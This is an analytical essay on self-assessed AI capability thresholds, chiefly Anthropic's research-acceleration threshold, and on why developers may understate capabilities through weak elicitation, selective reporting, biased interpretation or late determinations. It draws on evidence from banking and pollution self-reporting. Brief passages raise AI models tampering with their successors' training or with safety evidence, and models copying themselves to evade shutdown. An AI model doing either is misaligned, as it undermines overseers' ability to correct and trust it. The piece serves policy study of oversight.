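# Self-Assessed AI Capability Thresholds and the Incentive to Understate

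## What a self-assessed capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of an AI model's ability, or of AI's effect on the pace of research, at which a law or company policy places extra requirements on the developer. The threshold is self-assessed when the developer itself judges whether that level has been reached. Laws in Europe and the United States, and the safety policies of the largest AI companies, now rely at least partly on self-assessed thresholds.

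Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a self-assessed capability threshold for its own research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document on how it manages catastrophic risks, the company has to decide whether AI progress has doubled in pace, whether the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and whether even greater acceleration seems likely. If it concludes that all three are true, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, complete a set of ambitious security projects, and publish reports on both for an outside reviewer to examine. Otherwise, the policy leaves outside review largely optional.

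"Double" here means that one year yields as much progress as two years would have at the earlier, baseline rate. The acceleration factor, which is the number of baseline years of progress a developer now makes in one year, is then 2. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means making that gain in one year. No instrument measures the acceleration factor directly, so someone at the company has to estimate the baseline, choose a measure of capability, and work out how much of any speed-up came from AI rather than from extra staff and computers.

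On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in its existing models.

A determination is a developer's formal conclusion that a model, or the company as a whole, has or has not crossed a threshold. Crossing one obliges the developer to do, disclose or forgo certain things. When the same company makes the determination and bears these obligations, it may have a motive for understatement, which means reporting less capability or acceleration than its evidence supports, whether on purpose or through biased judgement. Even a good argument that this motive exists would not show that any developer has acted on it.

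### AI research automation and autonomy

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems. It comes in degrees. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The most complete form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step.

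Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a real gain in productivity translates only partly into faster progress. In the illustration above, if training compute keeps growing threefold a year, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up two to three times and estimates how much more research labour that would take. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, so that output rises with the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research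 moves faster, and Cotra's final, very uncertain guess is that doubling the pace of progress now requires researchers to work about ten times as fast. An AI company's staff could therefore feel enormously sped up, and report this in surveys, while the company remained short of its threshold.

The same policies also cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the ability to speed up AI research gets special attention, mostly because it affects all the other threats. Anthropic's stated reason is that faster AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be of little use against a danger that arrives within a few months.

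Another worry is that models used heavily inside an AI company could have the chance to tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic accepts that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the company should consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

Who can see the evidence matters at least as much for self-assessment. Anyone with access to a released model can test its knowledge of biology, but the pace of a company's research shows up mainly in its internal records. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has learned about the technology and its risks primarily from the AI companies.

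Autonomy thresholds often appear alongside research thresholds, and people easily confuse the two. An autonomy threshold concerns what a model can do with nobody directing it. The usual example is autonomous replication, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running. The worry is that people could not switch such a system off. The worry about research automation is speed, which does not require autonomy, since models could double the pace of progress while human engineers directed and checked every step. A model might also be able to rent servers and copy itself without being able to train a better one.

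Companies categorize threats differently. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, lists AI research and autonomous replication as separate threats, while Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy". Anthropic began in 2023 with a replication threshold and added one for AI research in October 2024.

### Capability, compute and what a yes costs

Some rules use a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 ×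 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP count before training starts, and two honest people doing the calculation would get similar answers. But the count measures what goes into a model. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the strongest model that fits under a fixed compute threshold grows more capable every year. The count also doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up the company that ran the training. A capability threshold addresses what people worry about more directly, but it is vaguer than a compute threshold.

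The consequences of reaching a threshold also vary widely. At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frontier frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development.

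*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the logic behind these thresholds most plainly. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development if they are not ready. This promises protection to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon. People who expect them late or never give up little beyond the cost of testing, because a model without the capability doesn't need the expensive safeguards. But the developer avoids those safeguards only if the model is judged to lack the capability, and the developer usually makes that judgment itself.

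### A speed limit read by the driver

Police could set a speed limit and enforce it with a camera and fines, or they could rely on drivers to watch their own speedometers and report themselves whenever they go too fast. Under the second system, the drivers may all be honest, but if no reports arrive, the police cannot tell whether nobody sped or some drivers sped without reporting it.

AI developers often have more discretion than those drivers. A rule can let them decide where the threshold lies, how to test for it, how to interpret the results, and when to announce their conclusion.

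Legislators have largely declined to set capability thresholds themselves. California's SB 53, as excerpted by METR, requires a large developer to publish its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the levels. The code of practice under the EU AI Act also has signatories define their own tiers of risk, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. This restraint is reasonable because nobody has a settled definition to put into a statute. After several revisions, Anthropic concedes that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

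*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common approaches to testing. A developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. It can test for one particular skill that experts think would-be attackers need to succeed but lack. Or it can simulate much of the harmful task, which takes more resources but gives more direct evidence. The developer picks the method it thinks fits the model.

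Testers' effort affects the result as much as their method does. The Carnegie Endowment explains that a model that appears to lack an ability may display it when testers change the prompts, train it a little further or give it better tools. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Half-hearted elicitation produces a lower score even if nobody falsifies anything.

Someone then has to interpret the scores. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds when it explained its February policy rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Longer studies did not resolve the question, especially since more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies ended. Anthropic reports that it applied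 the stricter safeguards in such cases, which is the opposite of understatement, but a company inclined to understate could have used the same ambiguity to justify weaker ones.

Evidence about the pace of research is also hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that outside researchers with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data found several plausible interpretations for much of the confidential evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that they also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which the company had not declared met. When evidence is this ambiguous, the result depends heavily on the burden of proof. Under a rule-out standard, a threshold counts as crossed unless the developer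 can show that it is not. If the rule had instead required proof of crossing, the same data could have led to the opposite determination.

Timing is the least conspicuous of the four decisions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis if a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Those 30 days start when Anthropic determines that this is so, not when the model acquires the ability, so a company could take a long time to decide and still meet the deadline. Even a prompt decision would lag behind events because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark trend reveals faster progress, the research behind it has already taken place. Anthropic's policy therefore counts a doubling that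 the company expects as well as one that it observes. This allows an earlier warning but makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders may be unable to check.

### From company policy to law

Developers adopted rules of this kind voluntarily before legislators required them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that developers adopt such policies widely, but predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* records that the British government issued a list of good practices that October. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The EU adopted its AI Act the same year, California enacted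 SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois had their own laws by 2026. Anthropic says the company frameworks helped inform the California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice. The main regimes now divide the decision as follows.

| Regime | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, which creates a presumption | The developer counts and notifies; the European Commission rules on any rebuttal |
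| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | The developer's size brings the duty to publish a framework; thresholds in that framework trigger the safeguards | The developer, for its own thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy | A doubled pace of progress linked to AI, or models able to replace all its research staff at competitive cost | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
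| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Each company's own capability levels for AI self-improvement or machine-learning research | The company |

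## The incentive argument, premise by premise

Under most of these regimes, each developer judges its own models against its own threshold. The argument that this encourages developers to understate their models' capabilities has four premises.

1. Crossing the threshold is costly to the developer.
2. The developer determines whether it has crossed.
3. The evidence leaves room for more than one answer.
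4. Outsiders are unlikely to discover an understatement, or to punish one that they discover.
5. So the developer has a motive to understate.

The motive to understate is stronger when the cost is higher, the evidence is vaguer and discovery is less likely. These factors differ between companies and between thresholds.

### What crossing costs

If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed its research threshold, it takes on logging, security projects and outside review. It also plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and to build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. This work needs skilled staff and computing power that the company could otherwise use to build models.

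The burden of crossing a capability threshold is hard to estimate because the company largely decides what crossing requires. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, points out that crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its own Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it can revise them.

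One clause could make the consequences of crossing the threshold much more serious. If Anthropic has such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same finding could therefore require some engineering time or make a company give up its lead, depending on how close its rivals are.

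Declaring that a threshold has been crossed also reveals information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists leaks of commercially sensitive information and greater legal liability among the burdens of reporting for developers. News that AI has doubled a company's pace of research is extremely sensitive commercially.

The premise fails if the developer would have taken the same measures anyway. It also fails if declaring that a model has crossed the threshold brings in customers, investors or political influence worth more than the safeguards cost.

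### Who decides

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model crosses the research threshold. Anthropic must commission a full outside review if it concludes that the model does and the public version of its risk report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A company that wrongly concludes that its model falls short of the threshold therefore escapes the duty to hire the reviewer who might have corrected it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with oversight of the company, can partly remedy this by requesting a review whatever the company has concluded. Anthropic has also invited METR to review its reports without first declaring that a model had crossed the threshold.

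This premise would no longer hold if somebody outside the company made the decision and had the evidence to make it well. Anthropic recommends something close to handing over the decision. Its policy describes the best long-term arrangement as one in which third parties determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. But a third party that saw only the tests the company chose to run, and the results it chose to share, would miss whatever the company left out.

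### Room for more than one answer

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 defined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. When Anthropic clarified the wording in April, it acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes researchers who work about ten times as fast, so a company whose researchers had only doubled their output would have crossed the threshold on the second reading but been far from it on the first. Anthropic settled on the rate of progress, which its staff still have to estimate.

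Ambiguity matters because it lets people who would never lie understate capabilities, and because it makes understatement hard to prove afterwards. The argument could hold without ambiguity, since a developer with clear evidence that nobody else could see might lie about it.

The premise is false for models far from the threshold. A model that cannot write a working program is plainly not automating AI research, so its developer has nothing to interpret. Evidence from outside the company can also settle the matter. METR thought Anthropic's February 2026 report did not give enough evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR still accepted that conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. There is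 the most room for disagreement near the threshold, where the determination also matters most.

### The chance of discovery

An understatement can come to light through outside reviewers, regulators, rivals, former employees or the company's later models, but each of these routes has gaps. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that there is no clear way to settle a dispute between a company and its hired evaluators over how serious a finding is. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not do so, or redact anything, but a reviewer in that position depends on the company's goodwill.

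Later arrangements were somewhat stronger. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, though METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it has followed its own policy, but the reviewer checks procedure, not whether the conclusions were right.

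The premise would be false if outsiders who could publish without permission had regular access to internal evidence, and if there were a penalty large enough to matter.

### When silence pays

Suppose a developer knows that it has crossed. If it declares, it pays the cost of crossing, C, and gains the benefit of declaring, B. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody discovers the truth. That happens with probability q and brings a loss, L, made up of fines, lawsuits and lost trust. A developer that cares only about these sums does better by staying silent when

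C − B > qL.

In an invented example, C is 100, B is 20 and L is 300. Declaring then costs a net 80. Silence costs 300q on average, which equals 80 when q is about 0.27. If the developer thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs it 30 on average, which is 50 less than declaring. If it thinks the chance is 50%, silence costs 150, which is 70 more than declaring.

The break-even chance of discovery depends heavily on the assumed values. If C is 200, silence is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 60%, but if B is 100, it is never profitable. If discovery also forces the developer to install the safeguards it had avoided, the loss rises from 300 to 400 and the break-even chance falls to 20%.

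Developers near a threshold rarely know that they have crossed it, and doubt lowers the expected loss from staying silent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it has crossed, and that outsiders would discover a crossing half the time. Its expected loss from silence is 0.4 × 0.5 × 300, or 60, which is less than the 80 it would lose by declaring. If it were certain that it had crossed, its expected loss from silence would be 150, so on these numbers it is better off not finding out.

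Economists have studied a similar choice among polluters and other offenders. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to a model in which the authorities catch offenders only some of the time. They identified two advantages: the authorities save money because they need not detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. But a person who cares only about the expected cost will come forward only if the certain sanction is no heavier than the average cost of staying silent. In the invented example, with a 10% chance of discovery, the net cost of declaring would have to fall from 80 to 30.

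The comparison with law enforcement is weaker here. A regulator can discount a fine and lose only some revenue. The burden of crossing a capability threshold consists largely of safeguards, so discounting it would give up some of the protection that the threshold exists to trigger. It is probably better to raise the benefit of declaring, the chance of discovery or the loss that follows discovery. Another difference is that a factory owner who dumps waste in a river knows it, whereas an AI developer has to pay for tests to learn whether it has crossed a threshold, and can choose how good those tests are.

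### Ways to understate

The crudest way to understate AI capability is to make a false statement. A company might conclude internally that AI has doubled its pace, then report publicly that it has not. This is risky, since a single internal document could prove the statement false.

Weak elicitation is safer, because the low score the company reports is genuine. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how weaker tests affect detection. It assumes that tests sometimes miss a dangerous ability but never detect one that is absent, so the results give only a lower bound. If the tests detect abilities at a constant rate k per unit of danger, the chance of noticing an AI model that is d units beyond the threshold is 1 − e^(−kd). For a model one unit beyond, a rate of 2 gives an 86% chance of noticing, and a rate of 0.5 gives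 39%. In one of the paper's illustrations, cutting the detection rate to a quarter triples the average delay before the tests reveal a crossing. In another, where testing becomes sparse a little way above the threshold, the better set of tests has about a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether, and the worse set has a 40% chance.

Disclosure rules can encourage weak testing. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, addressed the complaint that firms audit their own environmental compliance too rarely because they fear regulators will use the findings against them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed in a theoretical model that firms learn more about their products' risks when they are allowed to withhold bad results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* raises the concern that a legal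 duty to disclose safety test results may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed a problem would then owe less than one that barely tested. To apply this to AI models, a regulator would need to be able to tell good elicitation from bad.

A company can also test thoroughly and then report the results selectively. Without misstating any number, it might publish the benchmark on which progress looks steady and leave out the one on which progress has sped up.

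A company can understate its capabilities without omitting any data, by resolving ambiguities in favor of a lower result. Suppose it publishes all its data, which imply an acceleration factor of 2.2, but its staff could reasonably have set the baseline 15% higher. The higher baseline would reduce the factor to 1.9, below the threshold. Either baseline might be defensible on its own. The understatement comes from making several such choices and picking the option that lowers the factor each time.

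A company can also make a late determination, eventually reporting the truth but well after its evidence supported it. Bova and colleagues describe how a team can dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, which they consider common when a deadline is close. Delay benefits the company even if the truth always comes out, because it postpones the costs, and in a fast-moving industry a few months may be long enough to release a model.

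The last form is unconscious bias, in which the assessors believe every word they write.

### Why nobody has to be dishonest

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest, but the cases were hypothetical and nobody's job or fee depended on the answers.

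Their second experiment tested whether such people believe what they report. Volunteers in groups of four played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. Each adviser then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers guessed that their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

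Some of the advisers received a fixed fee and gained nothing from a high or low price, but their valuations also favoured their own side. This suggests that taking away an assessor's shares would not be enough if the assessor still answered to the AI company. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

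Another experiment found the same pattern in the criminal courts. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had. According to *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring instruments. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that working for one side makes experts feel part of a team, and that they unknowingly emphasise the evidence that suits that side and disregard the rest.

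None of these people were assessing AI models. But AI researchers who assess their own employer's models are much more attached to that employer than a volunteer is to a stranger, and judging how much AI has sped up research is at least as subjective as assigning a risk score.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how this kind of bias could enter a company's evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its autonomy tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs to the decision, and its most important table was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might nudge staff towards understating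 what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest-risk one. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue.

METR had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It is also natural to query surprising answers. But some of the staff who gave reassuring answers may have misunderstood the question too, and nobody went back to check. If a company double-checks only the answers that are inconvenient for it, it will correct only the mistakes that count against it, which biases the results in its favor even if nobody intends to mislead.

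### The burden of proof

Suppose a developer honestly estimates a 40% chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold. If the threshold counts as crossed when crossing is more likely than not, the developer reports that the model has not crossed it. Under a rule-out standard, where the threshold counts as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise, it reports that the model has, because it cannot rule out something it thinks is 40% likely.

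If ten developers are in this position and all have accurate estimates, on average four of them have crossed the threshold. Under the "more likely than not" standard, none declares a crossing, and four go without safeguards they need. Under the rule-out standard, all ten declare, and six pay for safeguards they don't need. The rule-out standard makes sense if a missed crossing does much more harm than a false alarm. People who worry about a sudden acceleration of AI research generally think it does, while people who think the danger is remote will think the six companies are wasting money.

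Anthropic's survey mixed the two standards. The company used it to help rule out a dangerous capability, but the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage.

Anthropic's written policies have also shifted the burden of proof. The May 2025 policy let Anthropic keep its lower safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is close to a rule-out standard. The July 2026 policy counts the research threshold as met "if we determine" that it is, so by default it is not met. But this policy is still cautious in one respect, because once Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, it need only find it plausible that automation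 accounts for much of the doubling.

A rule-out standard also changes the incentive to test. When a model is assumed to lack a capability by default, weak tests help a developer that wants to avoid declaring it, because a model that fails them looks safe. A rule-out standard assumes the model has the capability, and weak tests cannot show that it is absent, so the developer has to test hard to avoid declaring it.

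Even hard testing may not be enough. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". If developers applied the standard strictly, they might have to treat every fairly capable model as over the threshold, which would then no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a remaining chance of a harmful capability is acceptable. The burden of proof determines what an honest developer does with its doubts, but even with a strict limit of, say, 5%, a developer that assesses itself can report 4% when its evidence supports 40%.

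### Firms are not single minds

People within a company have different incentives, but the decision rule treats the company as one person with a single set. A "yes" might delay the product team's release and double the security team's budget. Safety researchers may have joined the company to make sure that it declares when it should. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, likewise treat sanctions on a firm and sanctions on its employees as separate tools. They observe that when firms report themselves, the authorities often shield the employees involved as well, but that schemes encouraging employees to report are rare.

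Anthropic's policy gives dissenters some help. The company promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, take anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In the invented example, silence stopped being the better choice once the chance of discovery passed 27%. If 200 readers acted independently, each would need only about a one in 650 chance of speaking up for the overall chance to reach that figure.

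Readers at the same company do not act independently, though, because they hear the same arguments from the same colleagues and many of them would lose money if the company suffered. They can also expose only the problems they recognise. An employee with the full report can spot a public summary that contradicts it, but may be unable to tell that the testers gave up too early. If the whole staff shares a bias, nobody will report it because nobody will notice it.

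Having many people involved can even produce an understatement that none of them intended. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 55% chance of a crossing and calls it "roughly even". A colleague drafting the report changes this to "possible but not established", and an executive concludes from the draft that the company has not crossed the threshold. Each of them shaded the finding slightly or just tidied the wording, but together they turned a probable crossing into a conclusion that there was none.

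### A motive is not an act

A motive to understate is not evidence that a developer has done so. Most people who file a tax return have a motive to understate their income, but that doesn't show that any particular person has. To show that a developer understated, someone would have to show that the evidence it held at the time supported more capability or acceleration than it reported. Showing that it did so deliberately would require further evidence.

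Companies sometimes act against the incentive to understate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic's August report revealed a good deal of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to admit all of them. This favourable verdict was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the report cannot check. Disclosing bad news voluntarily is still some evidence of candour, because a company bent on looking safe would have disclosed less of it.

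### What the argument predicts

If the motive influences what developers report, many of their findings should place models just below the threshold. Honest companies will report some of these findings too, since successive models that improve steadily have to come close to a threshold before crossing it. It would be more suspicious if a company's models stayed just below the threshold, release after release, while every other measure of their ability kept rising.

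If the incentive argument is right, developers should also be late to recognize that they have crossed a threshold. Lateness alone is weak evidence, because imperfect tests make honest developers late too. A better check is to compare what the same company tells different audiences. If it is quick to tell customers and investors how much AI has sped up its research, but slow to reach the same conclusion when assessing itself against its threshold, imperfect tests cannot explain the difference.

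If the incentive argument is right, companies should understate capabilities more often when crossing a threshold has more serious consequences for them. A company should be slower to acknowledge crossing a threshold that would halt its development than one that would require it to write a report. If it makes the consequences less serious, by weakening the required safeguards or redefining the threshold, it should declare a crossing sooner.

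Finally, understatement should be more common where the evidence is vaguer, just as the forensic experts' bias was larger on the more subjective instrument. A compute threshold leaves little to interpret, so a developer that wants to avoid one is more likely to stop training just below it than to misreport the total. A threshold for the acceleration of AI research leaves a great deal to interpret, since an error in any one of the estimates behind it can change the answer from "yes" to "no".

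## Evidence from other rules that let firms assess themselves

AI developers have made too few determinations for anyone to test these predictions statistically. Banks, factories and taxpayers have reported on themselves for much longer, and economists have found ways to check what they report. In most of the cases below, the reports were skewed in whichever direction saved money. Exceptions include firms that reported their violations voluntarily and banks that overstated their risks.

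### When a higher estimate costs money

Banking is probably the closest parallel, because regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate the risks that determine how strict their requirements are. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. The higher the model's estimate of a loan's risk, the more capital the bank must hold against it, and capital usually costs more than borrowed money.

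Germany introduced this model-based approach in 2007, and supervisors approved it one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a large bank's own estimates therefore set the capital requirement for some loans but had no effect on the fixed requirement for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Their data covered 1,603 German banks, of which 45 used their own models. Those 45 all estimated the chance that the borrower would default within a year, so their answers should have been similar. But the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital requirement put the chance of default at 1%, a bank whose estimate did would typically have put it between 0.71% and 0.78%.

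The banks seem to have known that the loans they rated as safer were no safer than the others. They charged similar or higher interest on those loans, and their losses on them were also similar or higher. If actual default rates had set the requirements for loans under the model-based approach, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. As the incentive argument predicts, banks that were short of capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower, and the mismatch between capital and losses was worse when the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs itself.

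Behn and colleagues found the problem mostly in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by more than on loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. This happened even though supervisors had approved every model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate did not change significantly, so staff do not appear to have lowered the estimates on loans already on the books.

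A second study, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017), covers trading rather than lending. Banks report a "value at risk", which is the loss that their trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should breach its own figure about 0.63 times a quarter. Taking bigger risks should not change this, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher reported figure. Across 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013, the average was 0.54 breaches, close to the expected number. But when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, with some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank understated its trading risk by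 roughly 20%.

A financial crisis can drain a bank's capital and make its models inaccurate at the same time, which would produce the same pattern without any motive to understate. Comparing each bank with its own average, and with other banks in the same quarter, partly addresses this problem. Begley and colleagues also tested whether banks responded to the penalty rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year enters a "yellow zone", where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, and has to prove that its model is sound. A bank that already expects to enter the zone has less to lose from another breach. Among banks with two to seven breaches in the previous three quarters, those likely to enter the yellow zone averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those likely to avoid it.

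This second test is less convincing than the finding about scarce capital, which draws on the whole sample. The second test rests on at most 24 observations from the yellow side, and a bank that has just had several breaches may simply have a bad model. Begley and colleagues reply that a model's quality is unlikely to drop sharply between three breaches and four. That is reasonable, but with so few cases, a couple of unlucky banks could strongly affect the result.

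### Clustering under a limit

If firms understate their results to stay under a limit, reports should pile up just below it, since a much lower figure would gain a firm nothing and might attract attention. Statisticians can look for this pattern even without evidence about any single report.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors' readings with a second set that independent engineering colleges took at the same places. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the ordinary system, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it.

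A pile-up like this can have innocent causes. A factory might do just enough to comply because cleaning up costs money, or the authorities might have set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. In either case, the second measurement should also have found most of the factories just under the limit, but it found only 19% there and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that 29% of the audit readings across all the pollutants they checked falsely showed compliance.

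The second measurement also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to protect their clients would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, so many of them probably never took the readings. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some of the false figures therefore came from auditors skipping the work and writing down a number that would cause no trouble, and the AI equivalent would be weak elicitation.

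### What a second source changes

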